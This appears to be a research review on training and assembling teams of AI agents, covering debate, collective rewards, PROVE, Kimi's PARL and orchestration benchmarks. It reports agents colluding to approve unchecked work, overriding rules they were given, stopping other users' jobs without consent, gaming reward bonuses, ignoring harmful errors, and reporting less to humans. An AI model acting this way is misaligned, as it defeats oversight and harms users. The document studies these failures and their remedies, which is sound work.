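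Pulici and colleagues call this advantage counterfactual and argue that training with it leads critics to correct the generators instead of copying them. But the generators answered before the critic wrote anything, so the generators' accuracy is an ordinary baseline, and on average the updates still train the critic to answer correctly and briefly.

The results fit this reading. The team scored 41.9 percent on five benchmarks, against 39.9 percent for untrained copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same arrangement. Critics trained with the standard GRPO advantage did 0.8 points worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6 percent of questions, more than any other model, but the next best reached 19.3 percent without training as a critic.

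### Questions without an answer key

MADA-RL can't be used where nobody knows the right answer, which is where debate is meant to be used. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure when the judge was wrong. The answer key was not used in the rewards, but it showed that debate with word limits had worked. On a disputed question, a developer would still notice a critic that won every debate, but might not notice a judge that was slowly getting less reliable.

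A critic can also point to the line that contains a mathematical error. Judging whether an experiment is worth running may depend on experience that nobody can break down into a chain of small claims, and Buhl and colleagues worry that debate would handle such questions badly. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from merely plausible or flattering ones outside mathematics. On questions of value, it isn't clear what would count as winning honestly. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude value judgements from their safety case.

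Even within mathematics, DeepMind's judge assessed only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as a success. If the critic found a flawed step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right, which is harder than confirming the flaw.

The best evidence from outside mathematics and code comes from debates between models that weren't trained to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hearing from a single advocate didn't help.

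Debate had mixed results with model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Developers who replace human judges with models to make training affordable can't assume that debate will help the models as it helped people. These questions also had known answers, and nobody had trained the debaters to win.

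For tasks with no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which is not used in training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal misleading arguments that fool only the weaker judge, but a wrong answer would still count as correct if the argument for it fooled both judges.

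## Whether training the members controls how the team behaves

In DeepMind's debate experiments, training made the generator more accurate, but the critic, which shared its weights, learned to win with unfair objections. That result seems to conflict with a well-known argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in the essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), that developers can give AI systems whatever behaviour they want. They argue that an employer can pay, persuade or dismiss an employee but can't edit the employee's brain, whereas a developer can read and change every weight of a model. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together in whatever direction raises the training score. A secret plan to betray the developer would use capacity that could otherwise raise the score, so Belrose and Pope expect training to remove it. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.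 Byrnes (2023) is much more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Someone who can train a model's weights still can't be sure what goal the model will learn. Suppose a person presses a thumbs-up button exactly when a model has made them happy. A model that aims to make people happy would then earn the same rewards as one that aims to get the button pressed, so which aim emerges depends on which the network learns more readily.

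The essay is about individual models. For its conclusion to hold for a team, the developer must also be able to measure the team behaviour that matters and send a training signal to the agents responsible for it. The behaviour must then persist when the agents' partners or the team's size change.

A team's results can change even when its members, on average, act as before, so measuring the members one at a time is not enough. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of a model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. One model's groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine copies had the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each copy had a different number. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts, and the copies chose the most popular destination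 about equally often (160 and 158 times), so the difference came entirely from how the copies were grouped.

### An organisation trained on one reward

Reinforcement learning from collective rewards (RLCR) is one of the largest attempts to train a whole team with a single score. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used it at the company General Reasoning to train a 120-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, which are more copies of the model, each with its own role description. They share files and a message board, and each can read any colleague's full transcript.

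The reward for run $i$ is everything that the environment pays to any of its agents:

$$R_i = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} r_{i,k,t}$$

where $k$ counts the agents and $t$ the tokens each one writes. The program compares 16 runs of the same task and assigns credit as Jha and colleagues did, with one advantage for the whole team. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent, unlike Moonshot AI with Kimi K2.5.

Two further pressures encourage teamwork. A run keeps only the rewards it earns within a time limit, which rose from 2 hours to just over 5 during training, so parallel work increases the reward if it gets more done in time. The program also penalises the organisation for each specialist it could have hired but didn't. The model therefore didn't learn to hire from the task rewards alone.

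After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The table shows the percentage scores for four ways of using the trained model on some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the organisation | Eight separate attempts, best one selected | Organisation with eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
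| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Searching for facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

Most of the organisation's advantage in accuracy comes from writing more. On the benchmarks where it beat one agent, a single agent with the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight separate attempts came within a point of the organisation on average. But assuming a fixed writing speed, the single agent with matched tokens took about three times as long as the organisation, and the separate attempts took about 1.8 times as long. Jha and colleagues add that Avalon's results don't establish a gain over a single agent trained on the same budget. About 90 percent of Avalon's training tokens came from team runs, so its single-agent mode got comparatively little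 training.

Training taught the model to work in an organisation. With eight hires, Avalon scored 3.6 points higher on average than it did working alone in the same software. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model without this recipe, lost 2.7 points, though part of that loss may come from unfamiliar tools.

The internal structure of the organisations changed too. No reward was based on having managers or reviewers, but in tasks that involved building software, lead engineers grew from about 1 to 11 percent of hires. Specialists read the lead's transcript 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead was mainly a builder. It made twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists, and only 6.5 percent of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31 percent for the others. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40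 to 67 percent. Opening plans that simply gave each agent one component fell from 71 to 36 percent, while plans with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 percent.

These shifts also appeared on held-out tasks, so they don't merely reflect a changing mix of training tasks. They are good evidence that a flat team reward can change how a group organises itself. It is less certain whether the leads and reviewers caused the higher scores, since many other things changed over the same 200 steps.

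### What the collective reward left out

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the organisations behaved when something went wrong. At every stage of training, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents told humans what was happening less and less often as training went on. In a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered.

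Zarov and colleagues call this pattern organisational insularity and suggest that it arose because training never rewarded reports to anyone outside. Their experiments don't isolate that cause. The deadline may also have contributed, because a message to a human takes time and earns no reward. Refusals persisted through training more than reporting did, although the team reward covered neither. Unlike refusing, which only requires leaving something undone, reporting requires an agent to take on a task that nobody assigned.

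Zarov and colleagues found problems in nearly all the publicly available training environments they used and had to repair them before training. The problems included reward hacking, incomplete task descriptions and missing reference solutions. Because the environments supply the team reward, such flaws make it a less reliable measure of the intended behaviour.

### Careful agents in careless teams

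Developers normally train a model to behave safely on its own, then let customers assemble teams from it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that training carries over to teams, using five Claude models with no further training.

In one task, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. The safety goal is to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases, and the business goal is to keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least 1,445 dollars. The agents therefore have to choose between the two goals.

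In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender without filling it with misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Its team scored 3 points lower than the single agent, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing single agents, and a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

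Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. The coders tested the assembled program less often than a single agent did, so they found fewer harmful errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often the right behaviour, but in this case no agent was assigned responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

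The table compares the safety of different arrangements with that of the plain team, measured as the percentage-point difference in sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column subtracts the part of that difference that a regression attributes to testing the whole program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
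|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Appointing one helped mostly because somebody then tested the whole program and acted on the result. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed these behaviours but seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though teams of Opus 4.6 were still about 8 points below a single agent in the news task.

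Several plausible remedies did not reliably work, including a group chat, having agents review each other's code, reviews focused on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. The last failure fits the explanation well, because when eight agents share a responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others.

The regression is weaker evidence than the experiment. The language model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts also had access to each run's final outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The behaviours also explained the gap less well in the news task. But Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the safety leads experimentally, so the leads' effect on the sepsis results doesn't depend on the labels.

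### One agent for each user

Agents can also neglect a common interest because each works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving all users with a group of agents that each served one user. In one of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that couldn't cover every job. A single Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while a group of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 percent.

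Larger groups were more passive. The share of agents that did anything fell from 82 percent in groups of 4 to 25 percent in groups of 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude groups at every size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, groups with 4 and 8 users did better than the coordinator.

In a second setting, patients' agents had to arrange urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts arrived over several calls, the agent dealing with the patient had all the relevant facts by its last action in 57 percent of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed, but still didn't book. Firmer instructions, such as not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the groups' success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. Groups of Opus 5 agents had done 11.5 points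 better without direct messages between agents than with them.

A shared reward may not solve these problems. It would give every agent an incentive to raise the total value, but it could also teach agents to cancel other people's work, unless the reward also took consent into account. In the computing experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

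The failures in *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* show that good behaviour in individual agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group, and that changing roles or instructions can greatly change how the group behaves while the weights stay the same. They don't prove that joint training would fail too, because nobody trained these agents to work in these groups.

### Training agents not to approve unchecked work

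A more direct test of gradient training is to try to remove a bad group habit with it. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PROVE* for collusion between two agents that check each other's work. They used a game by Shi and colleagues in which each agent solves a task and then accepts or rejects its partner's answer, over ten episodes. Agents are supposed to accept only after receiving their partner's complete work log. The logs are thousands of characters long, but the five messages allowed can carry only 200 characters each, so a complete log never arrives and the agents should always reject.

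The game's feedback discourages following the rule. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. If the partner is right 87 percent of the time, accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule therefore repeatedly gets feedback that it was wrong. After a few episodes it typically writes a note to itself that relaxes the rule, and soon both agents accept everything. With the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0 percent of episodes.

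Training on the game's own score would make this worse. A gradient-correct update, one that on average follows the team's expected reward, would here train the agents to collude. Adding a penalty doesn't solve the problem reliably. If a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one −1, and accepting bad work costs a further $\lambda$, then blind acceptance still pays whenever the partner is right with probability

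$$p > \frac{2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}$$

At 87 percent, the penalty has to exceed about 11, and at 95 percent it has to exceed 36. The agents therefore have a stronger incentive to stop checking as they get better at their tasks.

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence), rewards a verdict for the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, partner's work correct | +1 | −1 |
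| Complete log arrived, partner's work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A simple program checks whether the log arrived, so the reward doesn't depend on any agent's opinion. Without the log, rejecting is always better, however reliable the partner is. Once the log is there, a correct verdict earns more, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy.

Each action receives its own credit. A message earns the average reward of the two verdicts that follow it, and a private note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. The actions an agent takes to solve its own task earn +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program then compares each action with the same action in three other runs. Suppose three runs contain one improper acceptance each, all in the last episode, and a fourth contains two. Ordinary GRPO on the total reward would give the three better runs a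 positive advantage and so reinforce their improper acceptances. PROVE penalises the extra acceptance in the fourth run and gives neither positive nor negative credit to the one that all four runs share.

After 192 training games of six episodes each, the rate of collusion over ten episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent on new tasks. The agents solved their own tasks about as often as before (86.5 against 87.0 percent). Agents trained without credit for solving their own tasks did worse on both measures. After four updates, they solved 80.8 percent of tasks and colluded in 25.0 percent of episodes, compared with 86.7 and 8.3 percent for the full method.

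After training, the agents still heard that most of their rejections were wrong, and they then wrote notes relaxing the rule 32 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before training. But they acted on such a note in the next episode only 9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent before. Where messages were long enough to carry the log, the trained agents accepted the work 92.3 percent of the time once the log had arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject. They also still accepted some work without a complete log in that setting, although in many of those cases most of the log had arrived or it was in a format that the check didn't recognise.

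### New partners and larger teams

Luo and colleagues also changed the game after training. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log. The first two rows cover ten episodes and the others six.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Longer game than in training | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained agent with an untrained partner | 65.0 | 8.5 |
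| Reworded rule | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| Messages of up to 100 characters | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Messages of up to 400 characters | 51.7 | 1.7 |

The trained agent largely followed the rule even with an untrained partner, accepting improperly in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, but the partner continued to accept improperly in 69.0 percent of its own. This suggests that a developer could keep a check reliable by training only the agent that performs it. All these tests used pairs of agents in the same game, with the same three kinds of task, and the main results come from a single training run.

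In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which players have to cooperate with teammates and work out hidden roles, then tested it on three different games. Qwen3-4B's win rate against a much larger model rose from 33 to 81 percent on the training games and from 39 to 54 percent on the new ones. Some of the skill carried over, but the gain on the new games was less than a third as large.

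A larger team can require better behaviour from each member even when the task is otherwise the same. In Jha and colleagues' number task, an agent has to hear from every teammate. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 95 percent of the time, an agent gets the complete list 86 percent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 percent of the time in a team of sixteen. The number of combinations of teammates who have and haven't reported also grows from 8 to 32,768. A policy therefore has to learn a general rule, such as waiting for everyone, and follow it more reliably than its training required. This fits the poor results of Jha and colleagues' policy in teams of sixteen.

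Even training with teams of different sizes doesn't guarantee that a larger team will do better. Avalon trained with up to eight hires, but scored 43.7 percent on olympiad proofs with up to two, 45.2 with four and 39.0 with eight.

### How much of a team's behaviour a reward can shape

On an optimistic reading, these experiments extend Belrose and Pope's argument from models to groups. If a developer can score a group behaviour, gradient descent seems able to produce it. Avalon needed only a single team score to develop managers and reviewers that nobody had specified. PROVE almost eliminated a group habit with fewer than 200 games, and the agents kept to the rule despite constant pressure to break it.

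On a more cautious reading, team rewards shape only what they score, and developers need roles and rules for everything else. Avalon's organisations got better at their tasks while becoming less likely to alert a human. Prompts optimised with GEPA likewise raised a team's score while its agents stopped consulting each other. In *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, giving one agent responsibility for the whole repaired failures that the models' individual training had not prevented. Scoring agents' visible behaviour also has limits, because optimisation can favour communication that monitors don't recognise.

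The cautious reading fits more of the evidence, and PROVE partly supports it. The weights changed only after the developers had a clear rule, a check that the agents couldn't influence, and a reward that replaced the team's own score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and it often takes judgement to decide whether a team has looked after the safety of a whole system.

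None of these studies compares the two approaches directly, for example by training one team on a score for overall safety and giving an untrained team a safety lead. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward reporting to humans in later versions of RLCR. If agents trained that way also reported kinds of trouble that had never occurred in training, that would lend a good deal of support to the optimistic reading. If they reported only the kinds they had practised, developers would have to anticipate each kind of trouble to train for it.

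## Whether frontier agent systems are trained jointly or assembled

Avalon and PROVE show that joint training can change how a team behaves, but a developer can build a capable team without it. Several AI companies now sell products that run many agents at once, and users can't tell from these products how the companies trained the agents.

The simplest design joins separate models with prompts. In one test in *SwarmResearch* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 orchestrated sub-agents that ran on MiniMax-M2.5, a model from another company. Sonnet wrote no instructions and only chose which earlier solution each sub-agent should build on. The test used Sonnet, the stronger model, for this narrow job because MiniMax-M2.5 had struggled with it.

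A developer can instead use one model in every role and change only the prompt. With either kind of team, the developer can then train the orchestrator on team runs while the sub-agents stay frozen, or train all the agents together, as General Reasoning did with Avalon.

### Why shared weights blur the choice

These designs are easy to tell apart when each role has its own weights. Suppose instead that one model with weights $\theta$ plays both the orchestrator and a sub-agent, and that the developer trains it only on the orchestrator's output $o$, written in context $h_o$. For a small step size $\alpha$ and advantage $A$, the log-probability of a sub-agent's output $y$ in its own context $h_y$ changes by approximately

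$$\alpha\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h_y)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid h_o)$$

When one model acts as both orchestrator and sub-agent, training it on the orchestrator's output also changes its behavior as a sub-agent, to first order, unless the gradients for the two roles are at right angles. Nothing in the training ensures that they are. A model that learns to write brief instructions as an orchestrator may therefore also write briefer reports as a sub-agent, even though the update used no reports.

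Shared weights are poor evidence of joint training, which depends on whether the agents learned from runs in which they interacted. Training a model to search the web by itself improves a future sub-agent without any team runs. Developers can also train skills in separate models and merge them afterwards. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists nine specialists that the company trained with reinforcement learning for different domains and levels of reasoning effort. A single model then learned from all nine.

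### How Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator

Among the industrial systems in Zhang's survey, only Moonshot AI's came with a public account of training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator decides whether to divide a task, how many sub-agents to start and what each should do. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are model versions saved earlier in training. Training treats their replies like search results, as text that the orchestrator reads but did not write, so the sub-agents receive no gradient.

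Moonshot froze the sub-agents for two reasons. Credit was ambiguous, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents worked well, and training all the agents together was unstable. With the sub-agents frozen, only the orchestrator's weights change, and the sub-agents behave consistently from one update to the next.

Freezing the sub-agents leaves part of the credit problem unsolved. In the shirt example, a good plan would still receive −1 whenever a frozen solver made an arithmetic error. An orchestrator that makes dozens of decisions in a run also gets a single reward for all of them. Freezing saves the compute for updating the sub-agents, but they still need compute to generate text. Moonshot reduced the compute for generation by starting with small sub-agents and moving to larger ones later.

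The reward for a run $y$ on task $x$ has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

The last term scores the result. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything through one agent. Suppose an inexperienced orchestrator succeeds 65 percent of the time alone and 60 percent of the time with sub-agents, but could reach 80 percent with practice at delegating. A reward for results alone would train it to stop delegating before it got that practice. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for delegating makes the average reward 0.70 with sub-agents and 0.65 alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

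The orchestrator can collect the bonus by starting many sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, a problem Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. An orchestrator could presumably still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, which is a good reason not to keep them. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result.

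Within each group of runs on the same task, the update uses each run's reward minus the group's mean. It omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cause distortion when rewards take more than two values.

### Counting the slowest sub-agent

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in critical steps. A run consists of $T$ stages, and in each one the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The total is

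$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the orchestrator's number of steps in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is sub-agent $i$'s. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step starting three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage costs 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps brings the cost down to 16. Starting five more sub-agents that take 10 steps each leaves it at 31, although the total work rises from 53 steps to 103. The measure thus gives no benefit for useless sub-agents, but it doesn't charge for them either.

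The training tasks were also chosen to favour delegation. Many involved consulting a large number of independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files, which a single agent could hardly finish within its limits. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel. During training, the model's accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once both increased.

### What the swarm gained

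Moonshot compared the trained swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent. BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts, and WideSearch tests collecting many facts into a table. The in-house benchmark contains large jobs Moonshot designed for swarms. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its history when full | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
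| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

The swarm beats the single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but by only 3.5 points when the single agent may discard old text and keep searching. This suggests that the swarm helps largely because each sub-agent has a fresh context and returns only its findings. The remaining 3.5 points may come from better coordination or from more searching. These scores do not separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of running many agents. That would require testing the same swarm with an orchestrator that had not gone through PARL.

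The evidence on speed is stronger. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, which it then converts into time saved, so the figure may leave out delays such as waiting for a free processor. The post also reports that runtime fell by 80 percent in internal tests, a fivefold speed-up.

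### Later Kimi systems

Zhang reports that the next version, K2.6, raised the maximum from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. It still trains only the orchestrator. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* compares this to training a coach but not the players, and gives "clear accountability and training stability" as the reasons. The reward still has three parts, for the quality of the result, genuine parallel work and completed subtasks.

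It is less clear how Moonshot trained K3, which it released in July 2026. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but does not mention swarms. An undated product page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, offers a "K3 Swarm" and names PARL as the training method. But the page also repeats K2.6's limits and K2.5's range for the reduction in critical steps, so its description of the training may be left over from the earlier models.

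### Running many agents and training them to coordinate

A large team's work is evidence that a model can coordinate under the right instructions, but it is little evidence of how the model learned to. Zhang describes how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler in parallel, writing about 100,000 lines of code over roughly 2,000 sessions. Anthropic may have trained Claude to share work with other agents, or Claude may have managed with ordinary programming skills, a shared set of files and good instructions. The same doubt applies to an example in Moonshot AI's K3 launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), in which more than 20 sub-agents helped analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

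Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code includes built-in sub-agents for exploring code and planning, and lets users define their own. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for software agents that work in parallel. Zhang found that the public material on both products describes how they run agents, but not whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train coordination. Either company may do so without disclosing it.

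Zhang's survey covers material up to 4 May 2026. Its main industrial cases are Kimi, Codex and Claude Code, and it isn't meant to cover the whole market. It therefore can't be used to determine what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed since then, or how Google and xAI train their systems.

### How well models orchestrate

Researchers can test how well a model orchestrates sub-agents even if its developer doesn't describe the training. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. Every test used the same tools and the same pool of smaller models as possible sub-agents. The orchestrator itself had no tools and saw only part of the task, so that it couldn't solve the problem alone. The table shows scores for five of the orchestrators and for the best of the smaller models working alone.

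| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Finding the cause of a system failure | Treasure hunt | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| No orchestrator (GPT-5-mini alone) | 24.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

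A good orchestrator roughly doubled the best small model's performance alone, while a weak one added almost nothing. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 or the other large models alone, so the test doesn't show that a swarm beats its own orchestrator. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten, although it is the only model here with published training as an orchestrator. It was second only to GPT-5.4 on two tasks that depend on choosing and instructing sub-agents. But it was second to last on wide search, the kind of task on which Moonshot reported a clear gain from the swarm. The sub-agents and tools were different from those in its training, and the orchestrator couldn't run searches itself, so the skill it learned through PARL may depend on the system it was trained in.

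K2.5 also ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, as expected, since its training included a bonus for doing so. Qwen3.5-397B came close, however, so PARL may not be the cause. Gemini 3 Flash saved more time than K2.5 with a moderate number of sub-agents, because the time saved depends on whether the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

When a language model graded each stage, combining the sub-agents' reports got lower marks than dividing up the task or assigning the parts. PARL gives bonuses for starting sub-agents and for finishing subtasks, but none for combining reports, so that step affects the reward only through the final result. Gao and colleagues improved performance on several tasks without training weights, by collecting lessons from earlier runs and adding them to the orchestrator's prompt.

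### The case for training together

Joint training may improve coordination, but the clearest evidence still comes from small experiments. In one, Zhao and colleagues found that a pair of path-planning agents did far better after training together than after training separately. No company has published a similar comparison for a frontier system.

Speed is a second reason for training. An untrained orchestrator may not tend to run work in parallel, and a reward with a time limit can teach it to. Moonshot's and Avalon's results are both consistent with this, since each system improved more in speed than in accuracy over a single agent with comparable resources.

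Moonshot AI also argues that prompts are hard to maintain. In *Kimi Researcher*, which describes an earlier research agent, the company objects that hand-written workflows suit particular model versions and need frequent changes as models and environments change. For example, a developer may tell sub-agents to read at most five pages because the current model loses track after that. The limit will hold back a better model until somebody notices and removes it, whereas training would automatically adjust how much the sub-agents read.

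Training creates the same dependence in another form. Zhao and colleagues' agents nearly always failed after swapping policies. An orchestrator that has learned one sub-agent's habits may likewise need retraining when the developer replaces that sub-agent, which costs much more than editing a prompt.

### The case for assembling a team

Agent teams can achieve a lot with good rules and no joint training. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu et al., 2026) builds a research team of up to 16 sub-agents from existing models. The agents post their findings on a shared board, but the orchestrator decides for each task whether the assigned agent may read it. An agent that can't read the board isn't influenced by the first plausible answer another agent posts.

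The program also controls when the team may answer. At least one agent that worked on the question and one dedicated reviewer must confirm the answer, and one of the team's tasks must be to look for an alternative. If the checks take too long, the program no longer requires them, so that the run can end.

The table shows percent accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. MiroFlow is another multi-agent system, in which all results pass through a central coordinator.

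| System | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score for the model | 72.9 | 67.2 | not reported |
| MiroFlow | 66.0 | 61.0 | 70.6 |
| ArcticSwarm | 88.3 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

The comparison with MiroFlow is fairer because Yoon and colleagues gave both systems the same tools and limits. With Qwen, a majority vote among independent agents that used as many tokens as ArcticSwarm reached only 62.5 percent, so the gain didn't come from using more tokens. Letting every agent read the board lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and removing the checks on answers lowered it by 5.9. Yoon and colleagues had looked at 100 of the 830 questions while designing the checks, but both effects were about the same on the other 730.

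The rules worked with models from three developers, which weakens Moonshot's objection that workflows suit only particular model versions. This result doesn't show whether training would help, since nobody has trained a team to use this board.

Joint training also requires a lot of computation, which is another reason to assemble systems instead. If one run of a swarm makes 1,500 tool calls and training compares eight runs of each task, the agents make 12,000 calls to learn from a single task. Zhang notes that researchers mostly evaluate academic methods on runs of only 10 to 100 steps, so their results may not hold for runs this long. Training can also fail in ways that waste all of that computation, as when Feng and colleagues trained a team of search agents that learned to stop searching.

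An assembled team can include models from several vendors. A developer can't compute gradients for a competitor's closed model, so that model has to stay frozen. One possible compromise is to train an orchestrator to work with a changing pool of agents. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator assigns subtasks using a profile of each available agent's abilities, cost and tools. A developer can add an agent by writing another profile, without redesigning the workflow, although the orchestrator still has to use the new agent well. K2.6 also included a preview feature for coordinating agents from different vendors.

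Replacing a model can be difficult even in an assembled team. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become very unstable if it takes over a session that another model began, because K3 was trained with its own earlier reasoning always available. Giving K3 a new subtask is safer than having it take over one already in progress.

### Signs of which way developers are moving

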